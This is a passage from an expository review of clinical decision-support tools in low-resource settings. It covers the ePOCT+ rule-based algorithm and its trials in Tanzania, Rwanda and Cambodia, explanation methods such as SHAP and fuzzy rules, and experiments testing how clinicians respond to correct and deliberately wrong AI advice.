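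A software update can make a locally chosen threshold unsuitable. Carnimeo and colleagues note that different versions of the same product perform differently, so the share of people referred at a threshold of 32 may change from one version to the next. To guard against this, a programme can keep a set of local X-rays from people with known test results. Before installing an update, it can run the new version on that set and choose a new threshold if the results have changed. It still has to check the software's performance on current patients from time to time, because the old X-rays cannot show whether the population or the X-ray machine has changed.

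Better calibration can't make the software detect a disease it was not built to find. WHO warned in 2021 that the software it had assessed could not detect lung conditions other than tuberculosis. If a man with a long-standing cough has lung cancer, a low score may correctly rule out tuberculosis. If the clinic has no one to read the X-ray and treats the low score as a normal result, it will send him home.

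## A readable treatment algorithm in Tanzania

ePOCT+, a tablet tool for treating sick children, uses written rules that lead from a child's symptoms to a suggested drug. Health workers can read these rules, whereas a tuberculosis programme can choose the threshold for its X-ray software but its staff cannot follow how the software produces a score. Swiss and Tanzanian researchers built ePOCT+ for the nurses and clinical officers who provide most primary care in Tanzania. They mainly wanted to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, which helps resistant bacteria spread.

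The rules in ePOCT+ produce its advice, unlike a language model's free-text reasons or an explanation added to an opaque model. A clinician can find the step she disagrees with and ask the developers to change it.

### Writing the rules

Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023) describe how they wrote the rules in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*. They started from an earlier tool they had tested in Tanzania and from WHO's Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a set of charts for treating young children in primary care. They extended the age range to 14 and used national guidelines to add conditions such as injuries and urinary infections. Where a guideline was too vague to turn into yes-or-no steps, they looked for published studies.

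Evidence and practicality sometimes conflicted. For example, studies have found that pressing a child's skin and timing how long the colour takes to return helps to predict severe illness. But a survey of 30 Tanzanian health workers suggested that this test might not be feasible in primary care, so the developers left it out of the algorithm.

Thirteen clinicians reviewed the draft, and then a Tanzanian expert group that included health ministry representatives reviewed it. On new or difficult points, each member gave an opinion in turn before the group discussed the point and took a majority vote. The rules therefore rest partly on expert opinion, as Watson for Oncology's did. But the experts who voted on ePOCT+ knew which tests and drugs Tanzanian clinics had, and anyone can read the rules they approved. The developers also wrote software that lets clinicians draw the decision trees on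 a screen without programming. The tablet runs those same trees, so no programmer has to translate the rules into code and risk misreading them.

### A child with fever and cough

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a fever and a cough. The clinician enters the child's age, weight and symptoms, then checks for danger signs, such as convulsions, being unable to drink or vomiting everything. The clinician also judges how hard the child is breathing and may measure his blood oxygen with a finger clip. If she selects "severe difficult breathing needing referral", the tool will advise sending him to hospital. The screen marks such answers so that she knows what the tool will advise before she selects one.

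If the child is not severely ill, the clinician next checks whether he needs a specific drug. Tanzanian guidelines require a malaria test for every patient with a fever. The clinician also counts the child's breaths, because fast breathing suggests pneumonia. At several points where few children need an antibiotic, the rules also call for a quick blood test for the inflammation marker C-reactive protein (CRP). A low result counts against prescribing one. The tool then suggests a diagnosis and treatment, which the clinician can accept or refuse.

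The CRP level that justifies an antibiotic depends on how likely the child was to need one before the test. The calculation uses odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is among children who need an antibiotic than among those who do not. Suppose the experts want to treat only when the chance that a child needs an antibiotic is at least 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. If 5% of children at this step need one, treatment requires a result with a likelihood ratio of about 12.7. If another illness has raised a child's chance to 20%, a ratio of about 2.7 is enough. Tan and colleagues therefore allow a lower CRP cut-off for children with other illnesses. A doctor who thinks the cut-off is wrong can dispute that number without rejecting the whole tool.

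### The DYNAMIC trial

*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a cluster-randomised trial of ePOCT+ in 40 primary care facilities in the Mbeya and Morogoro regions. The trial randomly assigned whole facilities rather than individual patients, with 20 using ePOCT+ and 20 continuing usual care. Over 11 months, it enrolled 23,593 consultations in the ePOCT+ group and 20,713 in the usual care group.

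| | ePOCT+ | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed, where the clinician recorded the treatment | 23.2% | 70.1% | 46.4 points lower (35.2–57.6) |
| Antibiotic prescribed, counting every unrecorded treatment as an antibiotic | about 42% | about 73% | 34.2 points lower (26.4–42.1) |
| Clinical failure by day 7 | 3.7% | 3.8% | Risk ratio 0.97 (0.85–1.10) |
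| Referred to hospital | 1.2% | 1.0% | Risk ratio 2.08 (1.15–3.74) |

The second row is the safer estimate because clinicians in the ePOCT+ facilities did not complete the tool in about a quarter of consultations, and they may have skipped it most often when they had already decided to prescribe an antibiotic. Even if every child in those consultations received one, the drop in prescribing was still equal to about a third of all consultations.

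Prescribing fewer antibiotics is an improvement only if children still recover, so the trial also measured clinical failure, which meant that about a week later a child was neither cured nor better, or had gone to hospital unexpectedly. The researchers decided in advance to call ePOCT+ non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out a failure risk 1.3 times that of usual care. Given the failure rate under usual care, that margin would allow about 11 extra failures per 1,000 children. The upper end of the interval, 1.10, corresponds to about four extra failures per 1,000. The trial could not show whether the tool affects deaths, because only nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and 11 in the usual-care group.

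### Skipped questions and added antibiotics

Tan and colleagues suggest that duplicate paperwork may explain some of the skipped consultations. Some clinicians had to record the same patient in ePOCT+, an electronic medical record and a paper log.

Clinicians who used the tool did not always examine the child as its rules assumed. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024), observers sat in on 450 consultations with children under five at 18 of the facilities and recorded whether clinicians checked for 14 important symptoms and signs. Clinicians checked an average of 46% of them with ePOCT+ and 26% without it. The software required answers about nearly all of them before it would continue, yet observers saw clinicians with ePOCT+ measure breathing rate in only 29% of the children who needed it and ask about convulsions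 in 33% of consultations.

Many of the answers must therefore have been estimates or assumptions. The tool lets clinicians estimate the breathing rate because the developers feared that clinicians would otherwise invent a measurement. Tan and colleagues also point out that a clinician may reasonably assume that a smiling child with a runny nose has no danger signs. The rules are readable, but a reviewer could follow every step from "normal breathing" to "no antibiotic" without learning that nobody had counted the breaths.

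The observers also checked the main result. They saw clinicians prescribe antibiotics in 37.3% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 76.4% without it. Clinicians' own records from the same facilities and days showed 30.6% and 67.8%, so clinicians in both groups apparently under-reported antibiotics, but the difference between the groups was real.

A second trial, in Rwanda, shows which advice clinicians overruled. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 health centres that introduced ePOCT+ with 16 that adopted it five months later. Clinicians completed the tool in about 70% of consultations. Where they recorded the treatment, they prescribed antibiotics to 24.5% of children with ePOCT+ and 70.5% with usual care. When the researchers counted every missing record as an antibiotic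 prescription, the figures were 43.3% and 80.0%.

The Rwandan clinicians rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses that ePOCT+ proposed. They rarely refused an antibiotic it proposed, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were their own additions. Kulinkina and colleagues think this was too common to reflect only unusual cases, and attribute it to a persistent reliance on clinical judgment. Clinicians would also be likely to do this if they feared leaving an infection untreated more than giving an unnecessary drug.

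The Rwandan results are less reassuring about safety. Deaths and hospital admissions without a referral were more common in the ePOCT+ group, at 0.66% compared with 0.36%, a risk ratio of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.11–3.15). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the first group of centres already had sicker patients, since the researchers had not randomly assigned centres. They note that the difference was not statistically significant when they compared the second group before and after it adopted the tool. The risk ratio in that comparison was still raised, at 1.64 (0.94–2.85), so it does not rule out harm. However, most of the children admitted without a referral had improved within a week, and their recovery rates were similar whether or not they had received an antibiotic at the first visit.

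### How much readability contributed

The DYNAMIC trial cannot show that readable rules caused the fall in prescribing, because the ePOCT+ facilities also received CRP and haemoglobin tests, devices for measuring blood oxygen, and training in the tool. Mentors visited every two or three months and messaged or phoned several times a month. Clinicians could compare their facility's antibiotic prescribing with other facilities'. The usual-care facilities received tablets and the same general refresher training, but none of this support.

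An earlier trial suggests that the tests and the content of the rules matter. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues, 2017) compared e-POCT, the predecessor of ePOCT+, with an electronic version of the IMCI rules at nine clinics in Dar es Salaam. The e-POCT tool added tests such as CRP and reduced antibiotic prescribing further, to 11% according to Kulinkina and colleagues. Readability cannot explain that difference, because both tools used written rules.

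In Cambodia, a similar tool with readable rules, CRP tests and oxygen measurements did not clearly reduce antibiotic prescribing. Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing*, tested it at 30 health centres with 4,752 feverish patients aged one or over. Health workers received two days of training and occasional refresher sessions, but no close mentoring. They prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients with the tool and 60.5% without it. After adjustment, prescribing was five percentage points lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 24 points lower to 15 points higher, so the trial could have missed a useful reduction. Some centres prescribed antibiotics to almost every patient and one prescribed them to none, which made the average effect hard to measure.

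Wynberg and colleagues also recorded how often health workers followed each kind of advice:

| Tool's advice | Patients | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an antibiotic | 813 | 75.7% |
| Do not prescribe an antibiotic | 1,511 | 54.4% |
| Refer to hospital | 376 | 6.7% |
| Do not refer to hospital | 1,948 | 99.0% |

If health workers had always followed the tool, 35% of patients would have received an antibiotic instead of 56%. More than half of the antibiotics they prescribed went against its advice. But they may have been right to ignore much of its advice to refer patients to hospital. They complained that some of the danger signs were too common in patients who were not seriously ill, and severe outcomes were rare among the patients they did not refer. Closer compliance would have meant fewer needless antibiotics but probably also many needless referrals.

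Wynberg and colleagues think the lack of mentoring may explain part of the difference from Tanzania. Their tool also covered adults, which made it more complex, and health workers had little say in its design. None of these trials tested readability alone, which would require giving two groups of clinicians the same tests, mentoring and advice, and showing the decision tree to only one group.

Clinicians need to understand the rules as well as have access to them. During early testing of ePOCT+, they did not always see why a child had received a particular diagnosis, so the developers showed a simplified decision tree for each diagnosis. A nurse with a queue of patients has less time to study a branch than a panel of experts does, and has to understand it at a glance.

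### The price of written rules

Fixed rules work badly when a consultation does not go in the expected order. In one early test, a child with convulsions arrived while the clinician was seeing another patient. The clinician stopped using the tablet and gave the wrong type and dose of antibiotic. The developers added a button that opens emergency guidance at any point. They also added alternative drugs, because clinics sometimes ran out of the ones in the national guidelines.

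Rules that cover only a narrow range of illnesses don't help clinicians when a patient has something else, which frustrated users of earlier tools. Broader rules solve that problem but require more questions, data entry and checking. ePOCT+ reduces the number of questions by sometimes asking for an overall judgment, such as whether the child looks well or unwell. This makes use of what an experienced clinician notices, but the algorithm doesn't spell out how to make the judgment, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate such judgments are in these clinics.

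Revising the algorithm is slow because people have to agree on the changes. After each major change, the developers consulted the expert group again and sought approval from the health authorities. Rwanda, Senegal, Kenya and India each needed a separate version, with its own guidelines and reviewers. But people in each country can read what has changed, which they cannot do with an update to a scoring model.

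Machine learning might speed up the revision without hiding the rules. A program could search past consultations for a better CRP cut-off or a question that adds no useful information, and the experts could read the proposed change and vote on it. In the final stage of WHO's plan for digital guidelines, developers train and improve the rules on local data. In 2023, Tan and colleagues hoped to use data from their trials to find which signs best predict illness, but ePOCT+ still ran on rules written by people.

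The observations in Tanzania suggest that those data need checking first. If clinicians often enter a normal breathing rate without counting, breathing rate may appear not to help predict pneumonia, and a program may recommend dropping it. To avoid this, the developers would need a sample of consultations in which someone actually examined the child and recorded what happened afterwards.

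## Explanations shown to clinicians in Bangladesh and rural China

Unlike ePOCT+, a scoring model has no rules that clinicians can read, so developers have to add an explanation afterwards if they want clinicians to see why a patient got a high score. Clinicians in rural China wanted more explanation than their system offered, and researchers in Bangladesh asked clinicians which kind of explanation they preferred. Neither study tested whether explanations lead to better decisions. Experiments elsewhere have tested this, and they give little reason to expect that explanations will help clinicians recognize bad advice.

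### Alerts without reasons in rural China

In early 2019, all 18 first-level clinics in Pinggu, a rural county of Beijing, began using a system called Brilliant Doctor. About six months later, Wang, Wang and colleagues, who had no connection with the developer, studied it at six of the clinics for *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021). They spent ten days watching clinicians at work and interviewed 22 of them.

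Brilliant Doctor opens in a window beside the patient's electronic record. As the clinician types, it lists possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, such as 54.44% for a heart attack and 2.69% for gastritis, and highlights the symptoms it used. It also suggests tests and drugs, warns about dangerous prescriptions and finds similar cases from leading hospitals.

The clinicians could therefore see which symptoms the system had picked up, but not how it had weighed them. They complained more specifically that drug warnings were labelled "proceed with caution" or "critically forbidden" without enough explanation of why the system had raised them or how serious the danger was. Clinicians had to spend time working that out, and when there were many warnings they did not read them at all.

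The clinicians had little time. One participant said a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day, and a visit lasted about two to four minutes. The system offered a guided mode with about 50 screening questions, but it took at least ten minutes, so clinicians rarely used it and typed in a few symptoms instead. The system also had no link to the laboratory's records. Confidence scores could be as low as 30%, and the top suggestion was not always right. Wang and colleagues think missing information was one cause. A clinician who saw a score of 30% could not tell whether the illness was hard to diagnose or the system lacked a test result stored in another program.

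The system also had problems that better explanations would not have solved. Much of its advice was impossible to follow because it recommended scans the clinics could not perform and drugs they did not stock. The clinics could do blood tests, urine tests and electrocardiograms, and clinicians kept handwritten lists of the drugs available that week. National rules also limited which diseases they could diagnose. If they suspected hypertension, for example, they had to record "high blood pressure" and refer the patient. Surgeons found little in the system about wounds or fractures, and it did not take into account what patients could afford.

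Naming the source of a recommended dose on the screen might have prevented one error, because the doctor could have checked the dose before prescribing. He followed the system's dose of one pill a day for tamsulosin, a prostate drug. Some patients with severe symptoms took two without asking him and told him that it worked well. He then went to the pharmacy to read the drug's description, which allowed one or two.

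Despite these complaints, most of the clinicians said the system already helped with some of their work. They liked being reminded of diseases they seldom saw, and one said he felt more confident when the system agreed with his diagnosis. Their agreement is weak reassurance if both relied on the same few symptoms. Wang and colleagues did not measure the system's accuracy, so their study cannot show whether clinicians trusted it too much or too little.

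### How fuzzy rules and SHAP work

In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) tried to give clinicians in Bangladesh the explanations that clinicians in Pinggu had lacked. They built a model that estimates a pregnant woman's health risk, and explained it with fuzzy rules written in advance and with SHAP, a method that analyses a model's output afterwards.

An ordinary rule puts a patient in one category or another, so a woman's risk may jump on her 35th birthday. A fuzzy rule lets her belong partly to two categories. In the Bangladeshi system, ages 30 to 40 count as "advanced" and ages 35 to 50 as "high-risk", so a woman of 37 is in both. Suppose that she is 0.6 "advanced" and 0.4 "high-risk", and that her blood pressure is 0.7 "elevated". Two simplified rules might be:

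- If age is advanced and blood pressure is elevated, the risk score is 50.
- If age is high-risk and blood pressure is elevated, the risk score is 80.

A rule with "and" applies only as strongly as its weaker condition. The first rule therefore has a strength of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and her score is their weighted average:

(0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 62

The real system has 12 rules. It gives each conclusion a range of scores instead of a single number and finds the balance point of the combined ranges, but the principle is the same. A clinician who disagrees with the score of 62 can look for the rule or category she thinks is wrong.

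SHAP starts from a finished prediction and divides it among the patient's findings. Suppose a model predicts these risks for a woman with high blood pressure and high blood sugar, depending on which findings it has:

| Findings the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Blood pressure only | 40% |
| Blood sugar only | 30% |
| Both | 70% |

The two findings together add 50 percentage points, but the share due to each depends on which comes first. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 20 points and blood sugar then adds 30. If blood sugar comes first, it adds 10 and blood pressure then adds 40. SHAP takes the average over every possible order:

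blood pressure: (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30 points

blood sugar: (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 points

The shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point. Eight findings have 40,320 possible orders, so software uses shortcuts. It typically imitates a missing finding by substituting values from other patients.

The 30 points are blood pressure's contribution to the model's prediction, so lowering the woman's blood pressure would not necessarily lower her risk by 30 points. If the model has learned something false, SHAP will still divide the resulting false prediction among the inputs.

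### A made-up variable at the top of the list

Yesmin and colleagues trained their model on 1,014 records from a public dataset, each listing a woman's age, blood pressure, blood sugar, temperature and heart rate. They added a score for access to health care in each of Bangladesh's eight divisions. The model combines 400 small decision trees and classified 88.67% of the test records correctly.

The fuzzy score is only one of the model's eight inputs, so the fuzzy rules don't fully explain the final prediction. They could indicate low risk while the model predicts high risk. With ePOCT+, the rules a clinician reads are the ones that produced the result. The fuzzy score correlated only weakly with the women's recorded risk (0.298, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none), though Yesmin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the rules capture clinical knowledge.

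SHAP ranked access to health care as the most important input, ahead of every clinical measurement, and the researchers conclude that explanations should take social conditions into account. But the access scores were synthetic. The researchers created them from published regional figures and do not explain how they assigned each woman to a region. If they assigned regions at random, the scores could not contain real information about a woman's risk. If the assignment depended on her recorded risk, the scores gave the model part of the outcome it was meant to predict. In either case, the ranking shows which inputs the model used but is not reliable evidence of why women in Bangladesh become ill.

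This is a good reason for developers to use SHAP. A reviewer who saw an artificial variable at the top of the list would know to investigate it before any clinic used the model. But a clinician who saw "poor access to health care" would probably find it plausible, because it is a real cause of maternal deaths, and could not tell where the number came from.

### What 54.8% trust means

The researchers then surveyed 14 health professionals in Bangladesh. Ten worked in teaching hospitals and two in rural facilities, three specialised in obstetrics and gynaecology, and all had less than five years' experience. Each looked at three cases online and chose among three displays:

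| Display preferred | Low-risk case | Medium-risk case | High-risk case | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, SHAP and clinical measurements | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 (71.4%) |
| SHAP without fuzzy rules | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 (23.8%) |
| Risk score with little context | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 (4.8%) |

The clinicians clearly wanted more than a score alone. Whether they wanted fuzzy rules is less clear, because the most popular display also contained the most information, including the patient's measurements. Their preference for that display was weakest in the high-risk case, where a mistake would matter most. On average, they rated the clarity of the explanations at only about 3 out of 5.

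Fourteen clinicians were each asked about three cases and whether they would trust the explanations in practice. Of the 42 answers, 23 were "yes", 13 were "maybe" and six were "no". Yesmin and colleagues report that 54.8% of clinicians would trust the explanations, but that figure is the share of answers that were "yes". Trust was highest in the medium-risk case, with nine "yes" answers. The other two cases had 14 together, so at most seven of the 14 clinicians can have said "yes" every time.

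The clinicians' reported trust does not show that the explanations improved their decisions. The survey did not compare decisions made with and without an explanation, or check whether the clinicians trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation had led all 14 to trust a wrong prediction, the trust figure for that case would have been 100%.

The clinicians' comments were more useful than the percentage. The clinicians pointed out that the model's inputs did not include the woman's earlier pregnancies, how many weeks pregnant she was, or the baby's heart rate. Explaining the existing inputs could not have made up for this missing information.

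### Whether explanation or validation matters more

Susanto and colleagues consider explanation critical where other tests are lacking. They cite studies of tools that estimate the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, in which a list of the patient's risk factors helped clinicians interpret the result and explain it to the patient. An explanation can also reveal a mistake that clinicians can confirm without another test. If the screen shows that a high score is based on a blood pressure of 190, a nurse who remembers measuring 109 can correct the entry immediately.

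The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody could fully explain. Doctors had seen that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. On this view, a patient is better off with an accurate tool that nobody can explain than with a less accurate one that everybody understands. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add that existing explanation methods are too unreliable to guide decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use.

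Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn about explanations added after the fact, where an opaque model makes the decision and a second method produces a plausible account of it. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better, as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

The disagreement depends partly on what an explanation does to clinicians' behaviour. Suppose a clinician is right in 70% of cases on her own, and follows a tool in a fixed share of cases whether its advice is good or bad. Her overall accuracy would be:

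| Tool's accuracy | She follows it in 50% of cases | She follows it in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86% |
| 85% | 77.5% | 82% |
| 60% | 65% | 62% |

If an explanation only makes a clinician follow the tool more often, it helps when the tool is good and does harm when it is bad. The table also supports a reply to London. A tool that is 85% accurate and followed in 80% of cases gives better results than one that is 90% accurate and followed in half. But the clinician needs validation to know which row of the table applies to her. An explanation could replace some of that validation only if it made her more selective about which advice she followed.

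A clinic that cannot afford to validate an AI system locally might hope to rely on the system's explanations instead. Testing whether this works requires experiments that include cases where the AI's advice is wrong.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Many studies give participants only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations made participants more accurate. But all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made participants follow it more often would also have made them more accurate.

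Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did include wrong advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients alone, then six with AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

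One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
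|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models. That gain could be due to chance, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. When a heatmap highlights the spine, for example, the clinician has to work out that the model is guessing the patient's age.

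The AI misled these clinicians even though they had more to check it against than most clinicians in low-resource settings. A clinical officer with no laboratory might study a heatmap more closely because she has little other information, but she would need to know at least as much about X-rays as these clinicians did to see what was wrong with it.

Heatmaps may not add much to good AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap-style explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

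Written explanations have done better in one respect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The ranges below cover both correct and incorrect explanations from the model.

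| Advice | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with brief reasons | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians find and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list of five diagnoses supports this, but the comparison with unexplained advice does not, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasons as without them. The reasons helped mainly by leading radiologists to accept more correct diagnoses.

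Part of the gain also came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. Among cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison excludes the cases where AI made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasons. The explanations may have helped, but the 7.2-point gain over unexplained advice probably overstates their contribution.

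The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. This is another reason not to assume that what the 14 clinicians in Bangladesh preferred would lead to better decisions.

Clinicians can also reject AI advice too often. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct advice in only 10% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 85.6% of cases. An explanation that simply increased acceptance might help experts this cautious. A generalist who already accepts nearly everything, as the doctors in Mongolia reportedly did with Watson for Oncology, needs an explanation that reduces acceptance.

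Researchers can test whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation by giving them the same advice with false reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the findings and their contributions, then showed clinicians the altered explanations without telling them they were faulty. If false reasons raise confidence as much as true ones, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains. A larger version of this test in clinics without specialists would be more informative than another survey of trust.

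### Different reasons for the same alert

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In the blood pressure example, SHAP attributed 30 points to blood pressure and 20 to blood sugar. Another method might remove one finding at a time from the complete record. The risk falls from 70% to 30% without blood pressure and to 40% without blood sugar, so this method attributes 40 points to blood pressure and 30 to blood sugar. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. With more findings, the methods can also rank the findings differently.

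Yesmin and colleagues also used LIME to explain predictions for individual patients. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each and fits a weighted sum to the results. The explanation depends on how the software alters the record, so it may differ from SHAP's.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed this problem to seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The tool predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will deteriorate. For one patient, one explanation method gave as its main reason the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but another method's three reasons did not include that sign. For a second patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

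The clinicians did not mind conflicting reasons much, as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations most when a case was complex or the tool was new to them, and expected to need them less as they learned how well it worked. This is reasonable in an intensive care unit, where staff soon see whether a patient deteriorates. Staff at a clinic that refers patients and never hears back cannot learn a tool's accuracy that way. A wrong reason could also do more harm there, because a nurse might treat the wrong problem even if the alert is correct. Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts, so their interviews do not show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alert.

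### What clinicians in Jordan asked for

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 health professionals, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, held between November 2025 and February 2026. Some had used AI tools and others were imagining using them, so the interviews show what participants wanted from the tools rather than how they behaved with them.

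The clinicians wanted transparency, but much of what they asked for was evidence and authority. A senior cardiologist said there had to be proof that a tool "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist noted that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics from those in the United States, so advice based on American prescribing could be wrong. Local validation might reveal that problem, but a list of the patient's symptoms would not.

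A cancer nurse said she would trust a tool if her hospital had verified it, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Leaving this to the hospital is sensible, since she already relies on others to test drugs and laboratory machines. But the hospital's check is then crucial, because her trust is only as well founded as that check.

Seventeen of the 22 worried about errors that the AI presents with confidence. A surgeon thought that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident answer. Clinicians who notice an error may also not be free to act on it. An intensive care nurse said it was hard to tell a doctor that the AI behind an order might be wrong, and that nurses "carry risk but not authority". The cardiologist feared having to justify himself if he overruled correct advice and the patient came to harm. Abu Assab and colleagues recommend that hospitals define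 who may accept, challenge or override a recommendation, and how staff should record it.

A pharmacist described a tool that recommended a standard dose without accounting for the patient's herbal medicines, which patients in Jordan often do not mention. An explanation of how the tool chose the dose would have looked complete, but the pharmacist needed to know what information the tool had not collected.

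### What a useful explanation would contain

These studies suggest that clinicians need less information about a model's internal arithmetic and more about what it knew, how well it works locally and what they can do if they disagree. For the Bangladeshi maternal-risk tool, a display might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Example on the screen | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
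| Inputs used | Age 37; blood pressure 150/95, measured today; blood sugar 8.0 | Correct a wrong entry |
| Missing data | Weeks of pregnancy and earlier complications not entered | Ask the woman |
| Local performance | At this hospital last year, 30 of 100 flagged women had a serious complication, as did 5 of 400 unflagged women | Decide how much weight to give the flag |
| Guideline relied on | National guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy, which assumes a urine test | Check whether it applies in this clinic |
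| Way to object | A button that sends the case and the clinician's reason to a named obstetrician | Get a second opinion |

A clinician in Pinggu could have used the missing-data line to see that the system had no laboratory result, and the guideline line to check the dose of tamsulosin. The local performance line gives the Jordanian cardiologist the evidence he asked for without requiring him to understand the model, but someone has to follow up the women, including those the tool did not flag. At a new site, that line would have to read "not yet tested here".

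SHAP values could remain available to developers and reviewers, who have time to investigate why an artificial variable ranks highest. A clinician with two minutes per patient needs the shortest explanation that could change her decision, and Kenyan clinicians who used a language model also preferred short advice. The screen could usually show only any important missing finding and the tool's local track record, with the rest one tap away.

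None of these studies tested such a display, and some parts of it could make decisions worse. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription that the AI had advised them to accept. A warning about missing data could have the same effect, especially if it appears for almost every patient. Developers would need to test it with both correct and wrong advice, and count how often it improves or worsens a decision.

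The objection button would be useful only if someone answered. The obstetrician's reply would help the nurse with her patient and give her some of the authority that the Jordanian nurse lacked. The hospital could also look for patterns among the objections, such as repeated objections to a drug it does not stock. An objection does not prove that the tool was wrong, so the hospital would still have to record what happened to the patient.

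## Faulty advice and physicians in Pakistan

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and three other medical institutions in Pakistan tested whether teaching doctors that AI makes mistakes is enough to protect them from its bad advice. They gave physicians who had received this training a language model's advice on written cases and planted errors in some of it. The same group had already measured how much the model's ordinary advice helped, so the two trials together give a rough estimate of how much bad advice would cancel the benefit.

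### The planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups and gave everyone 75 minutes for the same six cases. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. One group received the model's advice unaltered, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

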